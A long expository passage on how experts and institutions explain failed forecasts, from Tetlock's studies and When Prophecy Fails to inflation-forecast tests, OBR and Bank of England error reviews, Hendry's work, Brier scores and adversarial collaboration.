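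Readers can partly get around this by supplying rates themselves. Suppose they split the 0.8 equally between a fast version of the theory, with a 50% chance per period, and a slow one, with a 10% chance. After eight quiet years, the two versions together still have a probability of 0.69, which looks good for the theory, but more than nine-tenths of that belongs to the slow version, under which the risk was never higher than the theory's opponents said.

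All of this assumes that the chance is the same in every period. Sometimes pressure builds up, as it does along a geological fault, and a long quiet spell makes the event more likely. Anyone who claims this about inflation should be able to identify what is building up and measure it.

### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

Consumer prices in the United States rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the fastest increase in four decades. If this was the inflation that the signatories had warned about, it should restore some, but not all, of the belief in their theory. With the 50% rate, ten quiet years followed by the event lower the theory's probability from 0.8 to 0.51, because that sequence had a probability of 1.6% if the theory was true and 5.9% if it was false. For a signatory who had said 20%, the theory would end up slightly more probable than at the start, but the letter would have been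 much less alarming if it had warned of a one-in-five chance of inflation over two years.

This was probably not the same event, either. The letter was about the bond purchases the Fed was planning in 2010, which ended in June 2011. In 2020 and 2021 the Fed bought far more bonds, the government sent money directly to households, and the pandemic disrupted the supply of many goods.

Asness's essay makes a somewhat better case for the signatories than the letter does. In 2014 he explained the missing inflation by saying that banks had left the new money at the Fed instead of lending it. He offered this explanation after the event, but it deserves some credit because it implied that inflation would appear when people spent the money, as happened in 2021. However, it also implies that bond buying is not enough to cause inflation by itself, which is close to what the Fed's defenders had been saying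 in 2010. Japan also casts doubt on a simple link between bond buying and inflation. Its central bank had bought far more bonds than the Fed relative to the size of the economy, and inflation there peaked at a little over 4%.

For anyone who had to act on the 2010 inflation warning, the delay mattered more than whether the forecasters deserved credit when inflation eventually rose. American consumer prices rose by about 1.7% a year between November 2010 and November 2020. Even over the twelve years to November 2022, which include most of the surge, the average was about 2.6%. An investor who sold bonds in 2010 to avoid inflation would have missed what Bloomberg in 2014 called one of the best trades available.

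### How experts explain their misses

The signatories' answers were fairly ordinary. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades recording experts' predictions and asking about them afterwards. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) drew on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. His earlier *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999) examined how experts reacted when their predictions failed. Tetlock had asked specialists in 1988 how the Soviet Union would change over the next five years, and had asked others in 1988 and 1989 whether white minority rule would last in South Africa. When he returned to the experts who had been wrong, most had hardly changed their minds.

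In the 1999 work he identified five defences, each of which could be valid. The last column shows what sort of evidence would support each one.

| Defence | Typical wording | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I said it would happen if the reforms went ahead" | A record that the expert named the condition beforehand |
| An outside shock | "Nobody expected the oil price to collapse" | A separate measurement of the shock |
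| Almost right | "The coup nearly succeeded" | Vote counts, troop movements, the plotters' plans |
| Off on timing | "It will still happen" | A visible cause of the delay, and a new date |
| Politics is unpredictable | "Nobody could have known" | Equally modest confidence before the event |

Tetlock's later list also included bad luck, which CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists with timing and close calls in its summary of the book. Another addition was the "right mistake", in which forecasters admit the forecast was wrong but say it was better to err in that direction. Asness used this argument too when he wrote that it would have been malpractice for an economist not to see a heightened risk.

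Experts who had predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian tended to say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded. Those who had expected minority rule to continue in South Africa thought it might well have lasted if not for two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

Experts used these defences more when they had been very confident to begin with, and when they scored high on "need for closure", a preference for quick, definite answers. Tetlock measured this by asking whether they agreed with statements such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways". The experts who defended themselves most strongly tended to keep their original confidence, while other mistaken experts lowered theirs.

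In some of his studies, Tetlock could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much experts should have changed their minds after an outcome. Beforehand, they had told him how likely they thought their own view of the situation was to be right, and how likely the outcome was on that view and on the main rival view. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, surprised foxes made about 59% of the change that their own estimates required, and hedgehogs made 19%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs became more confident when they should have become less confident.

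In the waiting example, four years without the predicted event should lower the probability of the theory from 0.80 to 0.55. A fox who made 59% of that change would stop at 0.65, and a hedgehog who made 19% of it would stop at 0.75, which is such a small change that hardly anyone listening would notice it.

### Histories that nearly happened

In a study published in 1998, Tetlock asked experts about historical events that had turned out as their theories implied. Many believed that when one country becomes too powerful, others combine against it, so Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock then asked them whether Germany might have won the Battle of Britain if its air force had kept attacking British airfields and radar stations.

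An expert who dislikes this suggestion can deny that the Germans could have kept it up, or that doing so would have won them the battle. The most popular response was to accept both claims but say that the effect wouldn't have lasted, because other forces would soon have brought history back to the same path. Britain might have fallen, for instance, but the Soviet Union and the United States would have defeated Germany anyway. This is a return-to-trend forecast about events that never happened, so no outcome can ever contradict it.

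An expert's defence of a failed forecast may still be true, and Tetlock cautioned that his data didn't show which experts were right about Hitler. Comparing the two halves of his study gives more reason for suspicion. Experts with a high need for closure were especially likely to dismiss near misses that threatened their theories, but also especially likely to accept near misses that excused their failed forecasts, as with the Soviet coup. Some of this may have been sound judgement about particular cases, but someone who thinks history is hard to deflect should be sceptical of both kinds of near miss.

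The defence that a forecast was almost right is clearly correct in some cases. In October 1995, Quebec voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. Someone who had forecast that Quebec would vote to leave Canada can fairly claim to have been almost right, because the vote count shows how close the result was, independently of the forecaster's theory. The same person should admit that if independence had won with 50.6% of the vote, the forecast would have been almost wrong and would have deserved only a little more credit than it does now.

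Saying that only the timing was wrong can also be a legitimate excuse. In November 1758 Clairaut announced that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn had delayed Halley's comet, and that it would pass closest to the Sun around the middle of the following April. He had a cause he could calculate and a new date that could have proved badly wrong, and he published both before the comet appeared. In contrast, one signatory of the 2010 letter said four years later that "inflation could come", which includes neither a calculable cause nor a date.

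### The flood that didn't come

Tetlock's experts mostly kept their beliefs when their predictions failed. A much more famous study reported that a failed prediction can strengthen people's beliefs.

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said beings from space had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers. No saucers came. Early on the morning of the 21st, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) the psychologists reported that members who had avoided publicity now telephoned the newspapers and kept their faith. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which describes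 how people try to reduce conflicts between their beliefs and what they see or do, became one of the best known in psychology.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that most of this is wrong. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two main followers, published the prophecy in a UFO magazine in September and October and announced a book of her teachings. Martin was telling local schoolchildren about her messages, which annoyed their parents.

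The psychologists also had some freedom to decide what counted as "after" the failure, because the saucers had failed to arrive on several predicted occasions. In early December Martin and a friend spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, after one missed pickup but before the date of the flood, she spent an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant. Kelly points out that the book treats the salesman's visit as part of a quiet period and the sergeant's as evidence of a new enthusiasm for recruiting. Some of Kelly's own evidence has the same weakness. It comes from 18 and 19 December, so a defender of the book can attribute it to the first missed pickup. The magazine articles from the autumn are harder to explain that way.

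The observers also influenced the group. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and made a speech about why he could not let himself doubt, which later looked like perfect evidence for the theory. Martin wrote the message about the world being spared only after Riecken went back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Another observer faked messages from space. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their assistants made up about a third of the group. The events of that night are therefore not good evidence of what believers do when left alone.

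The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and within two years she told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in the twenty-four volumes of her teachings that her followers later published. Laughead and his wife Lillian, the other main follower, stopped promoting the prophecy, though Kelly found no record that either of them formally recanted.

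Kelly calls Martin's statements recanting, which is fair about the flood, but they are also two of the defences in this section. Martin changed what being picked up meant, with Laughead suggesting that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", and then gave up dates altogether. She went on receiving messages from space for the rest of her life. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to this, because the leaders' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly answers that Festinger and his colleagues had set a narrower standard. They didn't expect followers of a failed Christian prophecy to give up Christianity, so believing in flying saucers shouldn't count as still believing in the flood. Kelly seems to be right by that standard. But in Lakatos's terms, Martin dropped an auxiliary assumption and kept the hard core, much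 as an economist might drop a predicted date and keep the theory of inflation.

Gulyas also doubts that the flaws in one study do much to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance, which also rests on many laboratory experiments. The notes don't easily support Kelly's charge that the psychologists knew their central claims were false. They show that the researchers interfered much more than they admitted and had seen plenty of recruiting before the 21st, but it is harder to establish what the researchers sincerely thought of this.

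Later researchers studying other failed prophecies mostly didn't find the burst of recruiting. A group of Pentecostals didn't begin seeking converts after their apocalypse failed to arrive, and a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Scholars of religion nevertheless tend to say that such groups usually survive. Kelly thinks survivorship bias has misled them, since a group that still exists is much easier to study than one that fell apart in a week. One influential review listed five survivors, but when Kelly checked them, two had collapsed immediately, one had lost most of its strength, and the fate of another was impossible to verify. Some groups do last, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, who still have millions of members after several of their dates for the end of the world have passed, although two studies found that they had more trouble recruiting after a date had passed.

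## How economists test forecasts

People can argue for decades about a single failed prophecy, but a central bank that forecasts inflation every quarter leaves a long record of errors, which economists can check with standard tests. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that the Bank of England uses. They check how large the errors are, whether the errors tend to go in one direction, and whether the forecaster made good use of the information available at the time. All of the tests use published numbers, so a forecaster can't change the results by blaming a shock or re-estimating u* (the equilibrium unemployment rate) afterwards.

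### An invented record

Suppose a forecaster predicts inflation once a year for six years. The table compares these predictions with a naive forecast, which is the previous year's inflation rate (2.0% before the first year).

| Year | Forecast | Outturn | Forecast error | Naive forecast | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.4% | −0.6 | 2.0% | +0.4 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.6% | −0.4 | 2.4% | −0.8 |
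| 3 | 2.5% | 2.0% | −0.5 | 1.6% | +0.4 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.2% | −0.3 | 2.0% | −0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.0% | −0.5 | 1.2% | +0.8 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 0.4% | −0.1 | 2.0% | −1.6 |

The mean-error test uses only the forecaster's errors, which average −0.4 points. To judge whether luck could explain that average, economists divide it by its standard error, which measures how much an average of six errors would vary by chance. The standard deviation of the six errors is 0.179, and dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.073. The ratio, called t, is about −5.5. An unbiased forecaster with six independent errors would get a t beyond 2.6 in either direction only one time in twenty, and one beyond 5.5 about three times in a thousand. This forecaster's predictions were almost certainly biased upwards, but the test does not show why. The cause could be a worthless theory, or a sound theory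 with a bad estimate of u*.

The six errors would be much weaker evidence if the forecasts overlapped. Suppose the forecaster had predicted the next year's inflation every quarter. The six forecasts would then cover only nine quarters, and a single jump in oil prices could affect four of the forecasts. If each quarter brings an independent surprise, six overlapping errors contain about as much information about the average error as two separate ones. Allowing for this shrinks t to about −2.3, which is not convincing with so little independent data.

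Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a test in 1969 that uses the forecasts as well as the errors. Economists fit the equation

outturn = a + b × forecast + error

and check whether a is close to 0 and b close to 1. In the invented record a is 0 and b is 0.8, because every outturn is exactly four-fifths of the forecast (real data never fit this neatly). So the forecaster wasn't too high by a constant amount, but exaggerated more when inflation was high. A reader who had multiplied each forecast by 0.8 would have been right every year. Of course, nobody knew the 0.8 in advance, and it may not hold in the seventh year.

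In 1987, William Nordhaus proposed a test based on how a forecaster revises predictions of the same event. If a forecast uses all available information, only news should change it, and nobody can predict news. Suppose a forecaster's prediction for growth in 2027 goes from 2.0% to 1.5%, then to 1.25%, then to 1.125%. Each revision is half the previous one, so a reader could have guessed that the forecast was heading to 1.0%. The forecaster had bad news early and took too long to use all of it.

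Nordhaus's test checks whether past revisions to a forecast help to predict the next one. It doesn't require the actual outcome, so it is unusually useful for variables that can't be measured directly, such as the natural rate of unemployment (u*), and anyone can apply it to official estimates. Failing the test doesn't prove that the forecaster misunderstood the news, since some institutions change their published numbers gradually to avoid looking erratic.

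To compare two forecasters, economists often use a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Economists square each error so that big misses count for more, subtract one forecaster's squared errors from the other's, and test whether the average difference could be due to chance. In the table, the forecaster's average squared error is 0.19 and the naive rule's is 0.80. But the t-statistic for the difference is only about 1.5, because more than two-thirds of the forecaster's advantage comes from the sixth year. The naive rule easily passes the mean-error test because its forecasts miss in both directions. The biased forecaster was probably still the better one to listen to, though six years aren't enough to be sure.

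Naive rules do better in practice than this example suggests. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian reported in 2001 that assuming inflation would stay unchanged had predicted US inflation at least as well as several Phillips curve models between 1984 and 2000. In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) tested eight methods, four of them based on machine learning, on American data up to 2026 and found that the same assumption was still hard to beat over short horizons. A forecaster who can't beat it deserves little credit for occasional successes, however good the theory sounds.

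### Which outturn counts?

Statisticians often revise the figures that economists use to check forecasts. In *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, Kuang (2026) therefore splits a forecast's miss into the error against the first published figure and the later revision to that figure. One forecast for June 2025 implied that a core measure of American inflation had slowed by about 1.6 percentage points from one three-month period to the next. Based on past errors and revisions, and assuming the two were unrelated, there was about a 98% chance that later data would confirm a slowdown. The later data showed that inflation had risen slightly.

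Revisions to economic data can even make a forecast that was too low look too high. In March 2023 the OBR forecast that British government debt would be 102.4% of annual output in 2024–25. Its June 2026 evaluation gives the actual figure as 93.2%, which makes the forecast look far too pessimistic. But in pounds, debt was £22 billion higher than forecast. The ratio fell largely because statisticians had revised their estimate of the size of the economy upward, partly by counting research spending differently.

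Coroneo (2026), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, notes that data revisions cause serious trouble for forecasts of growth but much less for forecasts of inflation. Agyekum and Obese's results fit this, as the accuracy of their inflation models hardly differed between training on the data available at the time and training on revised data.

A first estimate is a reasonable target for someone who trades on the day of publication, and using it avoids blaming forecasters for later changes in definitions. Later estimates include more information and are usually closer to the truth. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) takes the honest approach of comparing forecasts with both. It finds that the Bank's forecasts of growth, wages and unemployment look better against first estimates than against later ones.

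The Bank has also blamed the data for some of its mistakes. Eastern Eye quotes the Bank's complaint that revisions left staff without "the most accurate steer" in real time. Popper's rule is that anyone who blames the observer must support the claim with another observation. The revised figures are such an observation, but the Bank must then also accept them when they make its record look worse.

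### How the OBR explains its misses

The OBR's yearly review of its own errors is a legal duty. The June 2026 report covers, among other things, the March 2023 forecast that the government would borrow £85 billion in 2024–25. It actually borrowed £152 billion. The OBR divides this kind of miss into four parts: policies announced after the forecast, economic conditions that differed from the forecast, items that statisticians moved into or out of the public sector, and whatever remains. Adding up its tables gives the following, in billions of pounds:

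| Cause | Effect on spending | Effect on tax and other receipts | Effect on borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic conditions | +40 | +68 | −28 |
| Policy changes | +32 | −22 | +53 |
| Reclassification | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Remainder | +29 | −10 | +39 |
| Total | +101 | +35 | +66 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Economic surprises, mostly higher wages and prices, increased tax revenue by more than they increased spending, so on their own they would have reduced borrowing. Policy changes account for most of the overshoot. The two causes can't be fully separated, because the government raised departments' budgets partly in response to inflation.

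The OBR has evidence independent of the miss for the policy and economic parts. It published the expected cost of each tax cut when the government announced the cut, and statisticians measure wages and prices. It has no such evidence for the remainder, which resembles the residual that some growth economists took for technology. To its credit, the OBR doesn't present the remainder as a cause. It traces parts of the remainder to particular assumptions, such as an overestimate of how much of their investment budgets departments would leave unspent, and lists the models it plans to review.

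Blaming a shock is less convincing when other forecasters faced the same shock and did better. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) attributes much of its inflation error to the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, but that rise had already happened by March 2023, when the OBR forecast inflation of 0.9% for 2024. A month earlier, the median outside forecaster had expected 2.4%, and actual inflation was 2.5%. Slightly different assumptions about energy prices and interest rates may explain part of the gap. The OBR accepts that it also underestimated how long inflation would last.

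The OBR's explanation for underestimating the knock-on effects of energy prices can be tested. In March 2022 it assumed that these effects, such as workers demanding higher pay, would add 25% to the direct effect of energy prices on inflation. It later concluded that the figure was closer to 50%, because prices respond more strongly when inflation is already high, workers were scarce and could bargain for more, and higher interest rates took longer to affect people with fixed-rate mortgages. One episode can't show which of these reasons mattered. But the OBR has since changed its models, and energy prices rose sharply again in 2026 as conflict in the Middle East escalated. If scarce workers were the main reason, the knock-on effects should be smaller this time wherever the labour market is weaker.

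The OBR had less success in explaining its forecast for 2025. In October 2024 it predicted growth of 2.0%, including a boost from that month's Budget, but actual growth was 1.4%. Critics had complained that the OBR underestimates how much government spending raises output. The OBR replies that this now seems unlikely, because growth fell short by about as much as the boost it had assumed. That reply is weak because growth would have been 1.4% if the Budget had no effect and the rest of the forecast was right, but also if the Budget added a full percentage point to growth that would otherwise have been 0.4%.

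The report acknowledges that it's hard to be definite without knowing what would have happened otherwise, and lists other possible causes, including American trade policy, energy prices and a shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover. But the National Institute of Economic and Social Research faced the same events and came closer with its November 2024 forecast of 1.2% growth (*How Have the UK Economy and Our Forecasts Evolved Over 2025?*, 2026). This limits how much those events can excuse, although one good year could be luck.

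### The Bank of England after the Bernanke review

In July 2023, after British inflation had peaked at 11.1%, the Bank of England commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Fed. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate since the pandemic, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had seen a similar decline. He was more critical of how the Bank produced its forecasts. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* quotes him on a key model's "significant shortcomings" and on "complicated and unwieldy" systems. One of his twelve recommendations was that staff should regularly identify large errors and their sources, especially errors that can't be explained by surprises in inputs such as energy prices.

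The 2026 evaluation report was part of the Bank's response. Staff applied the standard tests to a decade of forecasts and published their code. They compared the Bank's forecasts with those from two statistical models, its main economic model run without human adjustments, and a survey of outside forecasters. None of these alternatives would have done better. Coroneo also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors.

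The tests also found that the Bank's wage forecasts were biased both before and after the pandemic, and that it had predicted too much unemployment since 2015. Publishing an error does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. Abiry and colleagues recount that the Bank's own evaluation office had already found bias in both kinds of forecast in 2015, and that staff research found it again in 2024.

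Staff estimated how much energy prices contributed to the worst inflation miss. At its peak in late 2022, inflation was more than eight percentage points above the forecasts from mid-2021. When staff reran their model with actual energy prices, about half of the miss disappeared. They attributed most of the rest to other global causes, such as supply-chain shortages. In *Central reservations*, a June 2026 speech, Taylor used a similar breakdown that also accounted for differences between the assumed and actual paths of interest rates, the exchange rate and government policy.

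Rerunning the model tests the explanation, because the miss might not have shrunk. But the test assumes that the model responds correctly to energy prices. If it exaggerates their effect, it will also overstate how much of the miss they explain. The period after the peak was a tougher test. Energy and other global shocks couldn't fully account for how long inflation lasted, and the Bank's medium-term forecasts of wages and prices were repeatedly too low. Staff suggest that workers were catching up with past inflation, or that firms now set prices and wages differently. Neither explanation has much support until it helps to forecast something else.

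Some of Bernanke's other advice could make the Bank's forecasts harder to test. Aikman and Barwell (2026), in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*, note that he recommended using more scenarios, giving less prominence to the central forecast, and dropping the fan chart, a graph with bands showing how likely different outcomes are. If inflation keeps landing outside a band that was supposed to contain it nine times in ten, readers can see that the band was too narrow. They can't test a scenario this way if it has no probability attached, though scenarios may well help a committee to think. The Bank still publishes a central projection, and its *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) includes a summary of the evaluation's findings alongside it.

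### Hendry's defence of models that fail

The best argument against judging theories by their forecasts comes from the Oxford econometrician David Hendry. His *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000) lists sources of forecast error, including a poor theory, badly estimated numbers, inaccurate data and changes in the economy. Many of these make forecasts less accurate without pushing the errors in one direction for long. He concludes that the main cause of repeated, one-sided failure is a sudden shift in an average that the model expects the economy to return to.

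Suppose that growth really does follow the return-to-trend formula, closing half of the gap to its average each year. The average has been 2% for decades, and then it suddenly drops to 0%. An economist whose model uses the correct formula but the old average gets these results:

| Year after the shift | Actual growth | Model's forecast | Model's error | Naive forecast | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
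| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | −1.0 | 2.0% | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.5% | −1.0 | 1.0% | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 1.25% | −1.0 | 0.5% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125% | 1.125% | −1.0 | 0.25% | −0.125 |

The model correctly describes how growth depends on the previous year, but it misses by a full point every year until someone updates the average it uses. The naive rule does not model causes, yet its errors halve each year because last year's figure already reflects the shift. When the average is stable and there is only ordinary random noise, the model does better, and the naive rule's average squared error is a third larger than the model's.

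In March 2009, according to the Oxford Martin School, Hendry was teaching a course at the Bank of Japan when news came that Japanese exports had fallen by 40% in a year. The audience asked for his forecast for the next month, and he proposed another 40% fall. They were horrified, because they expected exports to recover towards normal. Exports fell further, to about half their level of a year earlier. (The published figure is 70%, but it appears to be a change in logarithms, where −0.7 means a fall of roughly 50%.) Hendry and Mizon's *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* later compared a conventional model with an adaptive rule from mid-2008 to mid-2011. The rule's typical error was about a fifth smaller, although it overshot whenever exports changed direction.

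Crude forecasting rules can lose their advantage when forecasts reach further ahead. In a study of the Norwegian central bank's model, the crudest rule did worst when economists forecast twelve quarters in one go. When they split the same period into three and made a new forecast at the start of each part, that rule was the most accurate more often than any other method.

Hendry also warns against trusting a model because it forecasts well. He simulated an economy in which nearly every relationship between two variables changed sign halfway through, while the variables' averages stayed the same. Standard tests detected the change less than a quarter of the time. A government using the fitted model to plan a policy could have got the direction of its effect wrong. So a model's forecasting record, good or bad, is poor evidence of whether it describes causes correctly.

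Hendry (2017) is less forgiving of the DSGE models that central banks use. In *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, he attacks them partly for predicting growth during the 2008 crisis while output was collapsing. His main objection, though, is to their mathematics. The people in these models plan as if averages never shift unexpectedly, so a shift contradicts the theory itself and not only an estimate of an average.

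### What would count against the theory

If Hendry is right, one bad forecast can't refute a theory, and even a run of them may not count against it if an average has shifted. But anyone can claim such a shift, so that claim needs to be tested separately.

Forecast errors after a freak year differ from those after a lasting shift. After a freak year, they should be ordinary in size and fall on either side of zero. After a shift, they should stay on the same side until someone corrects the model. Bad luck is therefore the wrong explanation for a fifth miss in the same direction, and a forecaster who blames a shift should have corrected for it by then. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) criticise the Bank of England on these grounds in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* They argue that unpredictable shocks caused some of the Bank's misses, but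 that its errors were large, growing and all in the same direction, which was enough information to correct the forecasts sooner. They worked this out after the event, so the method still needs to be tested on the next surge in inflation.

Economists can also search past data for shifts instead of declaring one wherever a forecast failed. Hendry's method checks every date for a possible shift, using a test strict enough that 150 observations should produce fewer than one false shift on average. This limits how many excuses a forecaster can find, though it doesn't identify what caused a shift.

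The best evidence for a repair to a model is that it works again on a later event. In 1978 Hendry and three colleagues published a model of British consumer spending that had needed special adjustments around changes in purchase tax, which looked at the time like patches for failed forecasts. The same adjustments later predicted how spending would respond when the government almost doubled value added tax in 1979.

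The economist who lowered u* from 5% to 4% faces the same kind of test when unemployment next changes. If inflation stays flat again, with no separately measured shock and no sign that the central bank offset the pressure, the economist would have to move u* along with unemployment. The natural rate would then be following actual unemployment up and down, which is not a shift in an average. A slope close to zero would be the more likely explanation.

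## Setting the terms in advance and auditing a record

The economist who lowered u* from 5% to 4% could have avoided most of the argument by writing down in January what flat inflation would do to the estimate. The forecast itself, an 80% chance that inflation would rise by half a point by December, also left plenty to argue about. The economist hadn't named a price index, or said whether a rise of 0.4 points would count, or whether to use the first published figure or a later one. A version with fewer loose ends might look like this:

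| Item | What the economist writes in January |
|---|---|
| Event | Core consumer price inflation in December is at least 0.3 points higher than a year earlier |
| Probability | 80% |
| Source | The statistics office's first published figure, or November's if December's isn't out by the end of March |
| Hidden variable | u* starts at 5% and moves by 0.8 points for each point of surprise, in the same direction; nothing else in the model changes |
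| Giving up | If unemployment stays at 3% for two years and inflation is no higher at the end, the economist withdraws the claim that low unemployment raises inflation |

Most published forecasts lack anything like the last two rows. The rule for u* is a Kalman filter with a gain of 0.8, so a surprise of −0.5 points would lower the estimate only to 4.6%. The condition for giving up can be met even if the theory is correct. If u* really is 4%, and inflation is as noisy as in the earlier example, chance alone would trigger it about one time in eight. An economist who finds that too harsh can ask in January for the condition to require three years instead, but not later.

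### Questions with only one answer

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has similar requirements. Under its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, writers should define their terms, give a date, and name a data source and a substitute in case the source disappears. A question about the American consumer price index for October 2025 would have needed a substitute, because a government shutdown that autumn stopped statisticians from ever publishing the figure.

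The guidelines also include a check that Metaculus credits to Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say for certain whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because someone who could see the whole future would still have to ask what "decline" means. The 2010 letter's warning of "currency debasement" fails for the same reason. Metaculus suggests replacing the question about American power with several narrower ones, such as whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking of economies before 2050. A narrow question can miss part of the original, since a country could keep its rank and still lose influence. Asking several reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

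Even careful people leave gaps in their terms. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling meat grown from animal cells by the end of 2021. The terms included a maximum menu price of $100, but near the deadline it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as "regularly" selling something, so the two sides needed an arbiter.

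### Scores and tournaments

Once a question has a definite answer, anyone can grade the probability. The usual method comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle a dispute among meteorologists that had lasted more than half a century. In its common form, the Brier score is

average of (probability − outcome)²

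where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the economist makes ten forecasts at 80% and eight come true. Each hit scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and each miss scores 0.8², or 0.64. The average is 0.16. Claiming 100% every time would have scored 0.20, and a timid 50% would have scored 0.25. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by giving the probability they actually believe, and there is no reward for "might".

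The score can separate good forecasters from slightly worse ones only over many questions. If events really happen 70% of the time, someone who says 70% beats someone who says 60% by only 0.01 per question on average. That lead would stand out clearly from luck only after more than 300 independent questions.

Forecasting tournaments can supply many forecasts to audit. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe one that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2013. Five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions, on subjects ranging from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Their own Good Judgment Project won. Its best method of combining forecasts beat a plain average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. The method was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts.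 This last figure slightly overstates the project's skill, because forecasts are counted again every day and many questions get easier as the deadline approaches.

The project also put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. Some experts expected these "superforecasters" to fall back towards the average the following year, as merely lucky forecasters would, but they didn't. The researchers judged their own project, but they had little room to explain away a defeat because the intelligence agency chose the questions and the scoring rule.

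Tournaments grade people, though, and a good forecaster may not rely on any particular theory. An economist could score well on inflation by ignoring the Phillips curve. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose "reputational bets", in which rival camps agree beforehand how much a given result should change their confidence. They also offer a plausible hunch that people in tournaments learn to make more cautious claims.

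The most famous bet of this kind was made in 1980 between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarce, and he bet that five metals would be more expensive ten years later, after allowing for inflation. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. Because the terms were clear, nobody could dispute who had won, but the bet did not settle whether Simon was right about scarcity. According to the historian Paul Sabin, economists later reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 63% of the time.

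### Rivals who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design an experiment together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea after a painful experience with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, which he recounts in the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. He would design a study and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it fitted her theory. When she finally designed a test of his view and it went against him, he did the same.

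Kahneman called the advantage of already knowing the result the "15 IQ point benefit". Before the result, a person has to reason forwards from the theory and can't see how it could produce the unwelcome outcome. Afterwards, they can work backwards from the outcome to a slightly altered theory, which is much easier. People who do this are mostly sincere, and agreeing on the terms in advance doesn't stop them, but it does leave a record of what they agreed to. Kahneman's later protocol makes a mediator responsible for keeping that record and requires both sides to accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, so that an explanation devised after the first study becomes a prediction for the next.

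He reports that few people changed their minds. All three of his experimental collaborations gave messy results, and both sides had predicted something wrong each time. He came to see this as a benefit, because researchers left to themselves tend to choose experiments that won't contradict their own theory.

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network including the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, two years before Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated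 information theories of consciousness*. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, the study had 256 participants, supporters of both theories had agreed on what would count as a pass or a fail, and neither theory's central prediction held up fully.

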